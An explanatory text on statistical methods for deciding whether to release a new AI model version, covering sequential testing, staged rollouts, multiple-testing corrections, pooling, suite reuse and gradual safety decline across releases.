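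*Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (2026) covers a different kind of early stopping, in which every model answers the whole benchmark repeatedly and the evaluator may stop after any complete round. The method certifies that one model beats another by more than a set margin, and keeps the chance of any false certificate below a limit at every round. A gate could block a candidate if the method certifies that the baseline is safer by more than the margin, but the lack of a certificate wouldn't justify release. The result applies only to the benchmark's prompts, because every round repeats them.

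### The claimed 78% saving

Bhardwaj's framework for testing agents, AgentAssay, uses the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT). He reports that the SPRT cut the number of runs by 78%, from 100 to 22, "at equivalent error guarantees". He was measuring his own software, and his results don't show that the SPRT saves that many runs when finding regressions.

The agents passed every run in these experiments, so the SPRT stopped after 22 runs every time, with a standard deviation of zero. With the settings in Bhardwaj's worked example, it would have stopped after 20. The percentage reduction in runs depends on the number used for comparison. Bhardwaj chose 100, but the reduction would have been 56% against 50 runs and 89% against 200.

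No agent got worse, so neither method had a regression to find, and the paper reports a detection power of 0.00 for both. It describes experiments with deliberately introduced regressions as still in preparation. Until someone runs them, theory is the better guide. In Bhardwaj's example, an agent that should pass 90% of the time has either held steady or dropped to 80%, and he estimates that a fixed-size test would need 109 runs. He estimates that the SPRT would need 52 runs on average if the agent has held steady and 34 if it has dropped. His own formulas give about 54 in both cases, roughly half as many as the fixed-size test.

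The paper also claims a 100% saving from analysing stored records of past runs instead of making new ones. This can't apply to a release gate, because a new candidate has no past runs. Bhardwaj himself says in his theoretical section that only the baseline's runs can be reused. He also proposes starting the SPRT part of the way to a boundary based on earlier results. This is risky because, if those results came from the baseline, the test would count the baseline's safety as evidence that the candidate is safe.

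### Staged rollout

A release can itself be a sequential test. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter in its guide to running large services, recommends first sending a small share of real traffic to the new version, called a *canary*, so that engineers find defects while few users are affected.

*Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes how Netflix evaluates canary releases. Engineers watch the results continuously so that they can stop a faulty release as soon as the evidence allows. Ordinary tests don't permit continuous monitoring, so Netflix uses sequential tests, which control the chance of a false detection however often anyone looks.

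The same approach works for a language model, though rare failures make it slow. Suppose a service has a million conversations a day, and one in 10,000 produces an unsafe output. The developer sends 1% of the traffic to the candidate and uses an SPRT to distinguish a rate of one in 10,000 from a rate of two in 10,000, with both error rates set at 5%. If the rate has doubled, the test takes about 69,000 conversations on average, or seven days, and about 14 users get an unsafe output. If the rate has jumped to 1%, five unsafe outputs are enough to stop the test, which would take a little over an hour.

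Sending all the traffic to the candidate would reveal the doubling in under two hours, after the same 14 or so unsafe outputs. The small share helps because someone has to read the alert and switch the model back, and each hour of delay adds about eight unsafe outputs at full traffic but less than 0.1 at 1%. The small share also limits the damage from harms that the grader doesn't recognise.

Live traffic breaks some of the SPRT's assumptions. Because unsafe rates drift from week to week, the developer should compare the candidate with the baseline over the same hours instead of with a known rate. A user's conversations are correlated, so it is better to assign each user to a single version. The grader's false positive rate would also need to be far below one in 10,000, or people would have to check every flagged output.

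A rollout usually has several stages, such as 1% of users, then 10%, then everyone. If the developer starts a new 5% test at each stage, an unchanged candidate gets several chances to fail. Carrying one e-process through all the stages keeps the total chance of a false alarm at 5%. Moving to the next stage should also require evidence that any rise in the failure rate is within the margin, because a quiet day with 10,000 conversations is weak evidence at these rates. Some failures are too dangerous to look for on real users at any percentage, so the gate before release still has to cover them.

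### Early stops exaggerate the difference

A test can control its error rates perfectly and still give a misleading estimate of how much worse the candidate is. A test stops early only when the results so far are extreme, and extreme results are partly luck.

In the five-look Pocock design, the standard error at the first look, after 400 prompts, is about 0.67 points, so the test blocks the candidate only if the observed rise is at least about 1.4 points. If the true rise is 1 point, every test that blocks at this look will overstate it. Under O'Brien–Fleming, the observed rise must be above about 2.6 points to block at the first look. Patra and Jha warn that reporting an estimate from a test stopped early as if the test had run to the end gives a biased figure.

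When a test ends early with a release, the observed unsafe rate tends to be too low instead. In the SPRT above, a model with a true unsafe rate of 2% has about a 6% chance of giving 143 safe outputs in a row. The gate would then release it, correctly, with an observed rate of zero. If the developer publishes that figure, or uses it as the baseline's score for the next comparison, the next candidate will look worse than it is.

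Statisticians have formulas that correct for the bias, but it is often simpler for a developer to decide whether to block or release at the early stop, then run the remaining prompts and calculate the unsafe rate from the complete suite. If that is too expensive, the confidence sequence at the moment of stopping is still valid, and its width indicates how uncertain the true rate remains.

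## Testing many safety metrics at once

The tests so far have mostly compared one metric, the overall unsafe rate. A gate usually checks many, such as the unsafe rate on each topic, leaks of private data and unnecessary refusals. Suppose a developer tests 100 independent metrics at the 5% level and blocks the candidate if any of them shows a significant rise. If nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%, and the expected number is five. The gate would block almost every candidate, even a rerun of the baseline.

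### Three ways to correct for many tests

The *family-wise error rate* is the probability of at least one false positive among a set of tests. The *false discovery rate* is the expected share of false positives among the results a procedure flags. The table applies three common corrections to six invented metrics, sorted by p-value. Each cell gives the limit the p-value has to meet.

| Metric | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
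|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 0.004 | 0.0083, flag | 0.0083, flag | 0.0083, flag |
| Self-harm | 0.009 | 0.0083 | 0.0100, flag | 0.0167, flag |
| Fraud | 0.014 | 0.0083 | 0.0125 | 0.0250, flag |
| Harassment | 0.030 | 0.0083 | 0.0167 | 0.0333, flag |
| Privacy | 0.045 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 | 0.0417 |
| Copyright | 0.600 | 0.0083 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

Without any correction, the developer would flag the first five.

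- *Bonferroni's correction* divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each p-value has to be at or below 0.05 / 6. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances, so the family-wise error rate is at most 6 × 0.0083, or 5%.
- *Holm's procedure* uses Bonferroni's limit for the smallest p-value, then 0.05 / 5 for the next, then 0.05 / 4, and stops at the first failure. Here it stops at fraud. It also keeps the family-wise error rate at 5%. If *k* metrics haven't really changed, at least *k* are still in the running when the procedure makes its first mistake, so the limit at that point is at most 0.05 / *k*.
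- The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* compares the *i*-th smallest p-value with *i* × 0.05 / 6. It finds the last metric that meets its limit, then flags that one and every metric above it. This keeps the false discovery rate at 5% if the tests are independent.

Holm's procedure never flags fewer metrics than Bonferroni's, and it needs no extra assumptions. Šidák's correction is slightly looser than Bonferroni's, but *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) notes that it relies on independent tests, while Bonferroni's holds under any dependence between tests. With 100 tests and an overall false-alarm rate of 5%, the per-test threshold is 0.00051 under Šidák's correction and 0.0005 under Bonferroni's, so a gate gains little from using Šidák's.

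The choice between the two error rates can determine whether a result counts as significant. *ProactBench* (2026) calculated 36 correlations between benchmarks across 16 models. Three of the six correlations between one of its own measures and existing benchmarks were significant at the 5% level before correction. All three remained significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, but none did after the Holm correction.

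### Triage and blocking

Controlling the false discovery rate suits *triage*, deciding which results people should look at first. If a procedure with a 5% rate flags 40 of 400 metrics, about two of the flags will be false on average, and each takes someone about an hour to read. The 5% is an average over many uses, so a particular list may contain a higher share of false flags. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) gives a similar reason for the method's popularity in exploratory work, where missing real effects matters more than following up a few false ones.

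Benjamini–Hochberg works less well for deciding whether to block a release, because the limit for one metric depends on the others. It flagged harassment at 0.030 only because three other metrics had smaller p-values. Suppose a gate has 20 metrics. Ten measure style and have really changed, which the developer doesn't mind, and the other ten measure safety and haven't changed. The ten real changes raise the limit for the next metric from 0.0025 to 0.0275, so the chance of flagging at least one unchanged safety metric is about 24%. With Bonferroni's correction it would be about 2.5%.

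The developer also has to decide which tests to correct for as a group. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) groups tests by the claim they support rather than by convenience. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing model scores, counts every comparison the analyst made, including those left out of the write-up. A developer who looks at 100 metrics, picks the eight most worrying and corrects for only those eight has not controlled the error rate.

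### When every metric must pass

These corrections apply to gates that block on evidence of harm. They are unnecessary if the candidate must instead pass a non-inferiority test on every metric, by showing that any rise is smaller than that metric's margin. Statisticians call this combined test an *intersection-union test*.

Suppose the candidate has regressed beyond the allowed margin, but only on self-harm. It passes the self-harm test at most 5% of the time, and requiring it to pass 19 other tests can't raise that figure. The gate therefore misses a regression beyond the margin at most 5% of the time, without any correction for multiple tests. A candidate that is slightly worse on all 20 metrics, but within the margin on each, can still pass.

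Requiring a candidate to pass every test can often block candidates that should pass. If each of 20 independent tests has 90% power, a candidate with no regression passes all of them 0.9²⁰, or 12%, of the time. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, make the same calculation for ten metrics with 80% power each and get less than 11%. They propose dividing the accepted rate of wrong blocks among the metrics. For an 80% chance of passing all 20 tests, the 20% rate of wrong blocks is divided into 1% per test, so each test needs 99% power.

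With a 1-point margin and a flip rate of 1.8%, 90% power takes about 1,540 prompts per metric and 99% power takes about 2,840. If each metric has its own prompts, the whole suite needs about 57,000. Gates with small suites can flag many unchanged models even when they have fewer requirements. *AGO AI Quality Gate* simulated a gate on 20 to 200 items spread over general, specialist and critical questions. Under the more cautious of two settings, the gate blocked 24% to 49% of unchanged candidates or sent them to human review.

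### Spotify's rule

Spotify, the music company where Schultzberg and colleagues work, combines both kinds of test when it decides whether to release a change to its app. It sorts its measurements into four types. *Success metrics* are those the change should improve. *Guardrail metrics* must not get worse by more than a set margin. *Deterioration metrics* are monitored for any decline, and they include all the success and guardrail metrics. *Quality metrics* are used to check that the experiment itself worked, for example that users were split between the versions in the planned proportions.

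Spotify's rule is to release the change only if

1. at least one success metric is significantly better,
2. every guardrail metric passes its non-inferiority test,
3. no metric is significantly worse, and
4. no quality test fails.

A change needs to improve only one success metric, so the success tests share the 5% false positive rate. It has to pass every guardrail, so each guardrail test uses the full 5% but needs more power. Any one deterioration or quality test can stop the release, so these tests share a separate 5%. Schultzberg and colleagues give an example with five success metrics, five guardrails, two further deterioration metrics and two quality tests. The false positive limits are 1% for each success test, 5% for each guardrail and 0.36% for each of the 14 deterioration and quality tests, which include deterioration tests on the success metrics and guardrails. To release a good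 change 80% of the time, the company has to plan for about 97% power on each success and guardrail test.

The rule was simulated 100,000 times in each situation. When the change was good and the metrics were independent, the rule released it 25.5% of the time with no corrections, 32.3% with a correction for false positives only, and 85.9% with the full set of corrections. When the change had no effect, the fully corrected rule released it at most 4.5% of the time, compared with up to 11.3% without corrections.

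A model developer could use the same structure. The safety metrics would be the guardrails, the capability that the release is meant to improve would be the success metric, and the crash rate and grader checks would be the quality tests. The third condition would also catch a candidate that is measurably worse but still within a generous margin. The doubled data in the running example are such a case, with a p-value of about 0.003. If the 5% were split equally among ten deterioration and quality tests, the limit for each would be 0.005, and the rule would block that candidate.

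Spotify can give its experiments more power by including more users, while a safety team has to write more prompts. Schultzberg and colleagues describe how experimenters are tempted to leave out guardrails that would need too large a sample, then consider those metrics informally when they decide. The risk remains, and the calculated error rates no longer apply to the actual decision.

### Correlated metrics

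Metrics often rise and fall together. The unsafe rate for violence and the overall unsafe rate are calculated partly from the same prompts, and a change in the model's style can affect the grader on every topic. Bonferroni's correction is still valid, but stricter than necessary. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) compares four models in pairs, which makes six tests. Without correction, the chance of at least one false positive would be 26% if the tests were independent, but it was about 19% in the paper's simulation.

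Schultzberg and colleagues' simulations show how much an extreme correlation matters for five metrics:

| Correlation between metrics | At least one false positive, uncorrected | At least one false positive, Bonferroni | All five guardrails pass, 80% power each |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.7% | 5.0% | 32.8% |
| 0.99 | 6.2% | 1.3% | 76.5% |

Correlation between metrics therefore makes correction less necessary for difference tests and makes a set of non-inferiority tests easier to pass. Developers can use this by estimating how many independent tests the metrics are equivalent to, but Schultzberg and colleagues found that this method gave little improvement for ten metrics unless the correlation was strong. The max drop test that Kübler and colleagues used on benchmarks accounts for several metrics at once by simulation. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust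 the Results*, also warns against Bonferroni's correction when comparisons share test items.

Spotify uses Bonferroni's correction even though Holm's procedure detects more real differences. The confidence intervals that match Holm's procedure are complicated and sometimes infinitely wide, and planning the sample size is harder. Simplicity also matters for a release gate, because someone has to explain a blocked release to the team that built the model.

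### One weighted score or separate blocks

A developer could avoid multiple tests by combining all the metrics into one weighted score. A single test of that score has more power when several metrics get slightly worse together. Williams and colleagues averaged their forecast errors across the 20 categories and ran a single test. Such a test can't show which category is responsible for a difference.

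The weights also determine how much the developer will let one metric worsen to improve another. Suppose that the candidate's unsafe outputs fall from 40 to 30, but its *over-refusals*, or refusals of harmless requests such as how to kill a frozen computer process, rise from 40 to 75. If one unsafe output counts as much as five over-refusals, the score falls from 240 to 225 and the candidate looks better. If it counts as much as three, the same results raise the score from 160 to 165 and the candidate looks worse.

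Spotify has a similar problem, because a change that makes people play more music might reduce podcast listening. It therefore treats music minutes as the success metric and podcast minutes as a guardrail. A safety release could likewise be required to lower the unsafe rate without raising over-refusal by more than, say, 1 point. That limit is also a value judgement, but anyone can see what the developer has agreed to accept.

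Severe harms need their own fixed limits and don't belong in a weighted score. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* recommends separating mandatory gates from the metrics developers use for debugging. A weighted score fits best with the debugging metrics and is useful for ranking candidates that have already passed every mandatory gate.

### Partial pooling

Some metrics, such as the unsafe rate on a single topic, are based on only a few prompts. In *partial pooling*, the developer estimates each topic's unsafe rate from its own results and those of the other topics, relying more on the others when the topic has little data. A *hierarchical model* does this by treating the topics' true rates as draws from a common distribution, which it estimates at the same time.

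Suppose the overall unsafe rate is 2.6%, and the spread between topics suggests giving that average the weight of 50 prompts. A topic with 3 unsafe outputs on 20 prompts has an observed rate of 15%. The pooled estimate is

(3 + 0.026 × 50) / (20 + 50) = 6.1%

With 30 unsafe outputs on 200 prompts, the observed rate is 15% and the pooled estimate is 12.5%. Pooling adjusts the estimates for small topics more, so extreme results from those topics cause fewer false alarms.

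The estimates are usually more accurate too. *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (2024) found that a method of this kind had lower average error than separate estimates on subgroups of language-model benchmarks, even with 50 questions per group. At that size, the 95% interval around a true rate of 10% extends about 8 points in each direction. *SureMap* (2024) compared pooling methods and found that replacing every group's estimate with the pooled one worked best when data were extremely limited. With modestly more data, this method was no longer competitive, and it did badly on small groups.

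Pooling assumes that the topics resemble each other, which is a weakness for a safety gate. If the candidate has regressed on one small topic, pooling pulls the bad result towards the average, as if it were partly luck. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026) reports this effect in educational testing, where borrowing from other data made the intervals for very small groups more reliable but increased the error of the estimates when a group really differed from the borrowed data.

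A developer can reduce the risk by pooling only similar topics of similar severity, and by comparing models with and without pooling. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a trial of whether AI helps beginners with five laboratory tasks, compared both kinds of model and used the pooled one because it better predicted results left out of the fitting. For a severe harm, the developer should also report the raw count. If a model gives weapons instructions in response to three of 20 prompts, someone should read those responses whatever the pooled estimate is.

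### Averages hide local regressions

An average score can improve while results on part of the test suite get worse. In an experiment by Ma and colleagues, replacing one GPT-3.5-era model with its successor raised accuracy by an average of 11.8 points on 1,000 general internet comments but lowered it by 16.8 points on 174 discussions from GitHub, a site for programmers. The average over all 1,174 items would have risen by about 7.6 points.

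The losses were also uneven within the GitHub set. Toxic discussions made up 42.5% of the set but 90% of the answers that went from right to wrong. Severely toxic discussions made up 54.1% of the toxic ones and 66.7% of the losses among them. This smaller gap could be partly chance, because there were only 74 toxic discussions and the same ones were counted again for each pair of models.

Ma and colleagues test by slice in *CASPER*, published in August 2026, which ranks automatically chosen slices of the test set by how likely they are to have regressed. They tested it on 500 programming tasks in which an AI agent repairs real software. When they replaced the agent's model, the share of tasks it solved rose from 56.4% to 63.4%, but 13 of the 52 slices got worse. When they changed its prompt in another experiment, the share rose from 37.8% to 62.4%, but 12 of the 60 slices got worse.

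Some of those regressions are probably noise. The slices had between 5 and 19 tasks, with a median of 6 in the first experiment, and the researchers counted any rise in failures as a regression, without testing for significance. Arawjo's software doesn't report statistics for fewer than 15 items. *CASPER* also builds slices from tasks that the old version mostly solved or mostly failed, so a slice that the old version solved completely can only stay the same or get worse. If an unchanged agent solves each of ten such tasks 95% of the time, a rerun has a 40% chance of at least one failure.

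*CASPER* is more convincing for triage. It runs one to four tasks from each slice on the new version, then uses the results and the agent's activity logs to decide which slices to examine first. It did 8% to 49% better than a random order on its measure of how early the regressed slices appear in the list. It has not been tried on safety suites, which would need different signals from the logs.

Slicing also multiplies the number of tests. Twenty topics, five languages and four styles of request make 400 slices, and a 2,000-prompt suite would have five prompts in each. With larger slices, uncorrected tests at the 5% level would flag about 20 of the 400 even if nothing had changed.

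### Does correction hide harm in small categories?

The argument for correction is that an uncorrected gate blocks sound candidates so often that people stop trusting it, as engineers stopped trusting flaky tests. A developer who overrides the gate every week may also override it when a regression is real.

Critics reply that correcting for multiple tests makes real harm harder to detect, especially in small categories. Suppose a test would have 80% power on its own but is one of 100. Bonferroni's limit of 0.0005 reduces its power to about 21%, and restoring 80% takes about 2.8 times as many prompts. With 52 slices the limit is 0.00096. If all ten prompts in a slice went from safe to unsafe, McNemar's exact test would give a p-value of (1/2)¹⁰, or 0.00098, which is still too high to count as significant.

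Under this rule, a developer can also make a model more likely to pass by adding unimportant metrics. Adding 80 of them to 20 important ones reduces the limit for each important metric from 0.0025 to 0.0005. As *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* points out, correction makes positive findings harder to declare but doesn't show that the remaining effects are zero. "No significant regression after correction" is therefore an even weaker basis for release than "no significant regression".

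I think the critics are right about severe harms and the defenders are right about long lists of minor ones.

Tiered error budgets give each level of severity its own rule, which the developer must set before seeing any results.

The formal basis is *weighted Bonferroni*, which Hartog and Lei (2026), in *Family-wise Error Rate Control with E-values*, describe as a standard building block for such procedures. It lets the developer divide the 5% unequally among the tests, as long as the shares add up to no more than 5%. With 100 metrics, the developer could give 1% to each of the four most severe and divide the remaining 1% among the other 96. The chance of detecting the regression in the example above would then be about 56% for each severe metric, up from 21% with equal shares, and about 11% for each of the others. Hartog and Lei also extend the idea to tests by betting. If the developer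 runs one bet per metric on the same stream of results, the weighted average of the bettors' wealth is also the wealth from a valid bet. When it reaches 20, the developer can conclude that at least one metric has got worse, however often anyone has checked the results.

*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* reports that many teams, as a rule of thumb, accept a catastrophic failure rate below 0.1% on high-risk scenarios and almost no violations of hard constraints. It allows teams to treat minor context leaks less strictly.

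A gate with three tiers could work like this:

- *Severe harms* each have a fixed ceiling and a non-inferiority test with a small margin. The candidate has to pass all of them, so they need no correction, but they need enough prompts for high power.
- *Moderate harms* have difference tests that share a 5% false-alarm budget through Holm's procedure.
- *Slices and minor metrics* go through Benjamini–Hochberg, or a looser cut-off for very small slices, and a flag leads to more testing instead of a block.

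The developer writes new prompts for each flagged slice and retests the slice on those alone, correcting only for the number of slices retested. A slice that had only ten prompts, too few to ever reach the corrected limit, can then be retested on several hundred, and the developer writes extra prompts only for slices that showed some sign of trouble.

Tiers don't help with a harm that nobody has identified, and a severe category with 20 prompts will fail its non-inferiority test until someone writes more. This failure is inconvenient, but it delays the release instead of exposing users to a harm that hasn't been tested enough.

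## Using one suite for many candidates and releases

A correction for testing many metrics covers only one decision about one candidate, but developers run the same suite on dozens of versions during training, fix the failures, and run it again at the next release. The error rate can then be far higher than the gate's stated 5%. The developer may pick a version that scored well by chance, training may adapt to the prompts, or small increases in unsafe behavior, each within the gate's margin, may add up across releases.

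### Picking the best of twenty checkpoints

A *checkpoint* is a copy of the model that the developer saves during training. Suppose a developer runs twenty checkpoints on the 2,000 prompts, submits the one with the fewest unsafe outputs, and lets the gate use the same results. Suppose also that all twenty are truly 1 point worse than the baseline. A non-inferiority test with a 1-point margin should release such a model only 5% of the time. But the twenty scores differ by chance and the developer submitted the best one, so the gate would release it more often than that.

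The table shows the effect if 1.8% of prompts flip and the checkpoints differ from each other as much as each differs from the baseline.

| Checkpoints tried | Average rise the best one shows | Chance that the best one passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 points | 5% |
| 5 | 0.75 points | 17% |
| 20 | 0.60 points | 34% |
| 100 | 0.47 points | 56% |

The candidate in the running example showed a rise of 0.6 points. If it was the best of twenty checkpoints, that result would be typical of a group in which every checkpoint was a full point worse than the baseline. Checkpoints from late in one training run are more alike, so luck affects the best score less, but random sampling alone still has an effect. If the developer ran the baseline twenty times and kept the lowest score, that score would be about 0.3 points too low on average.

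The developer can correct for this by dividing the 5% among the twenty checkpoints. An unchanged candidate then needs about 2,400 prompts for an 80% chance of passing, instead of 1,110. Alternatively, the developer can choose the checkpoint on one set of prompts and test only that checkpoint on another set, at the full 5% level. This second method also works when nobody counted how many versions the team tried.

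*BRIDGE* (Sunaryono, 2026), an October preprint, measures how often the rule "accept any update that improves the validation score" goes wrong when the same data are used to choose and judge the update. A *false improvement* is an accepted update that does no better than the old model on held-out data. Across five collections of datasets, 12.5% to 25.6% of accepted updates were false improvements. When the validation score rose by half a point or less, the share was 38% to 64%, compared with 0% to 4% when it rose by more than 2 points.

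The proposed gate, BRIDGE, works as follows:

1. It splits the labelled data, usually 1,800 examples, into three parts.
2. It picks the best of 173 candidate settings on two parts and judges that choice on the third, then repeats this so that each part serves once as the judge.
3. It resamples the combined results 20,000 times and accepts the update only if the gain exceeds 0.5 points in at least 95% of the resamples.
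4. If it accepts, it chooses the final settings again using all 1,800 examples.

The share of false improvements fell to between 0% and 1.7%, only partly because the data were separated. On 11 new datasets, the simple rule had a false-improvement rate of 19.1%. Separation alone reduced this to 10.8%, and the resampling test alone reduced it to 7.0%. With every safeguard except separation, the rate was 2.7%. Adding separation lowered it to 1.1%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Separation mattered more when there were more candidates to choose from. On another 11 datasets with 11,249 candidate settings, the rate was 9.2% without separation and 3.4% with it.

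The gate also turned away many good updates. Per 100 decisions on the 11 new datasets, the simple rule accepted 59.5 updates that really gained more than half a point, and BRIDGE accepted 24.9. Sunaryono tested only models that make predictions from tables of data, such as patient records, and leaves deep-learning and foundation models, which include language models, to future work. BRIDGE also requires an improvement, while most releases require only evidence that safety hasn't got worse, so a safety gate could keep the separation and replace the last test with a non-inferiority test.

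### When training adapts to the suite

Developers fix the failures that a suite finds. In the running example, the baseline gave 40 unsafe outputs in each of two runs, and 12 of those in the second run were on prompts it had answered safely in the first. Suppose the developer adds the 40 prompts that failed in the first run to the training data with safe answers, and the new version learns only those answers. Its next run should give about 12 unsafe outputs, or 0.6%, although its rate on new prompts of the same kind is still 2%.

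The suite can then hide a regression. If the new version's unsafe rate on prompts it wasn't trained on also rises by half, to 3%, the suite would show only about 18 unsafe outputs, or 0.9%, and the gate would approve the release as a large improvement.

Fixing known failures is fine, and the 40 prompts remain useful for checking that the fixes last. But results on those prompts no longer estimate how the model behaves on prompts it hasn't seen.

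A suite can also become less reliable without anyone training on it. If a developer repeatedly adjusts the system prompt after seeing the score, they learn something about the suite's particular prompts each time, and some of the changes they keep will fit those prompts by chance. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) explains why the usual corrections fail here. Dividing the 5% among twenty candidates works if the developer chose all twenty before seeing any results, but not if the results of the first nineteen influenced the twentieth.

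### How many decisions a suite can support

*Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) describes a tool that calculates how many labelled test examples are needed for a given number of release decisions. The user writes a release condition, such as "the new model must be at least 2 points more accurate than the old one", and sets the error tolerance, the required reliability and the number of decisions. The tool counts the decisions and, after the last one, prompts the user for a new test set. The developers can then use the old one for development.

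For a condition on one model's accuracy, the basic formula is

*n* = (ln *M* + ln(1 / *δ*)) / (2*ε*²)

Here *ε* is the tolerance, *δ* is the accepted chance of an error, and *M* is the number of models the test set might have to judge. If developers never see the results, 32 decisions involve 32 models. If they see whether each model passed, they can build one model after a pass and a different one after a failure. The number of possible next models doubles with each decision, so 32 decisions allow up to 2³² models, and the test set has to be large enough to be right about all of them.

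With a tolerance of 1 point and a reliability of 99.99%, the requirements are:

| Use of the test set | Labelled examples |
|---|---|
| One decision | about 46,000 |
| 32 decisions, results hidden from developers | 63,381 |
| 32 decisions, developers see pass or fail | 156,956 |
| 32 decisions, a new test set for each | about 2 million |

Comparing two models takes about four times as many examples with this method. Renggli and colleagues need fewer because successive versions mostly agree. If at most 10% of answers change, 32 comparisons need 29,000 examples with the results hidden and 67,000 with pass or fail shown. Only the examples on which the versions disagree need labels, about 2,200 per comparison.

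The same counting works for a release gate. One decision needs 1,110 prompts. If the suite has to last for ten decisions with a 5% chance of missing at least one regression, it needs about 2,100 prompts when the results stay hidden and about 4,000 when developers see pass or fail.

These figures hold only if developers see just the verdict. A list of failed prompts contains far more information than a pass or fail, and no suite of realistic size can allow for every way a developer might use it. But developers need to read failures to fix them, so any prompts they read should be removed from the set used to decide the release.

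Another option in ease.ml/ci is to keep the test set while models fail and replace it as soon as one passes. Until then, every earlier result is a failure, so the set needs no more examples than if the results were hidden. This suits a gate that few models pass, because a gate that approves most candidates would need a new suite at almost every release.

### Showing developers less

Developers need some feedback during training, and two methods limit how much it reveals.

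The *reusable holdout* uses an open set of prompts and a secret one. In Thresholdout, Dwork and colleagues' version, the developer can study the open set freely and ask whether a result on it also holds on the secret set. If the two results agree, the developer learns only that they agree. If they differ, the developer gets the result on the secret set with random noise added. This should catch, for example, a model trained on known failures that has an unsafe rate of 0.6% on the open prompts and 2% on the secret ones.

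The number of questions the secret set can answer grows exponentially with its size, as long as the number of times the two sets disagree grows no faster than the square of that size. This is only a growth rate, so a developer with 2,000 prompts can't use it to calculate how many questions they can ask. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) describes a stricter version that answers only yes or no.

The Ladder, which Blum and Hardt (2015) designed for machine-learning competitions, reports a new score only if that score beats the previous best by a set step. Otherwise it repeats the previous best. Suppose the step is 0.5 points and the best unsafe rate so far is 2.0%. For versions that score 1.9%, 1.7% and 2.3%, the Ladder would report 2.0%. For a version that scores 1.4%, it would report 1.5%, because it also rounds to the nearest 0.5 points. Developers therefore can't tune the model to small random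 differences.

Blum and Hardt submitted entries designed to exploit the feedback from a standard competition leaderboard. As submissions increased, that leaderboard's scores quickly became inaccurate, while the Ladder's scores had only a small bias. On entries from a real competition, where little overfitting had occurred, the two leaderboards did not differ significantly.

The Ladder isn't a release gate, because a version that has become worse gets the same answer as one that hasn't changed. Its mathematical guarantee is also weak for small suites. Leaving out constants, the error bound for 20 submissions on 2,000 prompts is about 17 percentage points, although that is a worst case and unsafe rates near 2% vary much less than the bound assumes. If several teams each use their own Ladder on the same suite, the suite becomes unreliable sooner. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*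 (2015) calculates that the number of examples needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

The experiments in these papers used classifiers, competition entries and synthetic data. The closest to a language-model release is a trial by Renggli and colleagues on eight successive versions of a program that sorted messages by emotion, using 5,509 labelled messages. Their basic formula would have required 44,268, but with their improved formula 5,509 were enough for all seven comparisons to within 2 points. The same calculations should apply to safe and unsafe marks on independent prompts. But these methods limit what developers learn from scores, and can't stop a failing prompt, or a rewording of it, from entering the training data.

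### Small rises that add up

Safety can also decline even when every gate decision is correct. If the margin is 1 percentage point and ten successive releases each use all of it, the unsafe rate rises from 2% to 12% without any release failing the gate. With a large enough suite, a candidate that is 0.9 points worse than the last version passes reliably, as it should under the rule. The decline can happen without anyone intending it, because each team may accept slightly weaker refusals in exchange for a more useful model.

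Drug researchers call this *bio-creep*, and it happens when each new drug only has to be not much worse than the last one approved. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied the same problem in medical software that learns from data, which is much easier to update than a drug. They simulated a program that detects a disease and measured its sensitivity (here, the share of ill patients it finds) and specificity. An update was acceptable if neither measure fell by more than 5 points and at least one rose.

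In one simulation, each proposed update lowered either sensitivity or specificity by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25 points, alternating between the two. Each update was acceptable compared with the version before it, but two in a row lowered both measures by 1.25 points. In another simulation, the proposed updates improved for 15 periods and then alternated between worsening and improving every ten periods. The table shows the average final sensitivity over 50 runs. Final specificity was almost the same.

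| Approval policy | Slow decline | Rises and falls |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Compare with the latest approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Compare with the first version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Compare with every approved version, with an error budget | 77.8% | 79.9% |

In the simulation of slow decline, comparing each candidate with the latest version allowed a loss of about 7 points after roughly nine approved updates. Comparing with the first version prevented this, but in the other simulation it let the program lose much of what it had gained, because a version could be worse than the one before it and still beat the first.

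The policy in the last row, aACP-BAC, did nearly as well as the best alternative in both cases. It tests each candidate against every approved version, from oldest to newest, and stops at the first failure. It also limits the expected number of bad approvals over a moving window of 15 periods to 0.2, so each candidate gets a small part of that budget. A related policy returns some of the budget when a version proves better than the previous benchmark.

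The protection delayed good updates. When every proposal was much better than the version in use, the related policy and the simple comparison with the latest version ended at about the same sensitivity. Over the whole run, however, the related policy averaged 75.7% and the simple comparison 77.1%. The protection also depended on patients staying much the same. In a simulation where the better version kept changing over time, the budgeted policy ended with a sensitivity of 63.3%, compared with 77.3% for never updating. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) also notes that error budgets control the error rate only if the data come from the same distribution throughout.

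### Anchors, budgets and fresh prompts

A release gate can borrow from these policies by keeping an *anchor*, a fixed earlier version that every candidate must match within the margin, in addition to the baseline. If the anchor's unsafe rate is 2% and the margin is 1 point, the unsafe rate can't go much above 3%, however many releases follow. The two tests need no correction for multiple testing because a candidate must pass both.

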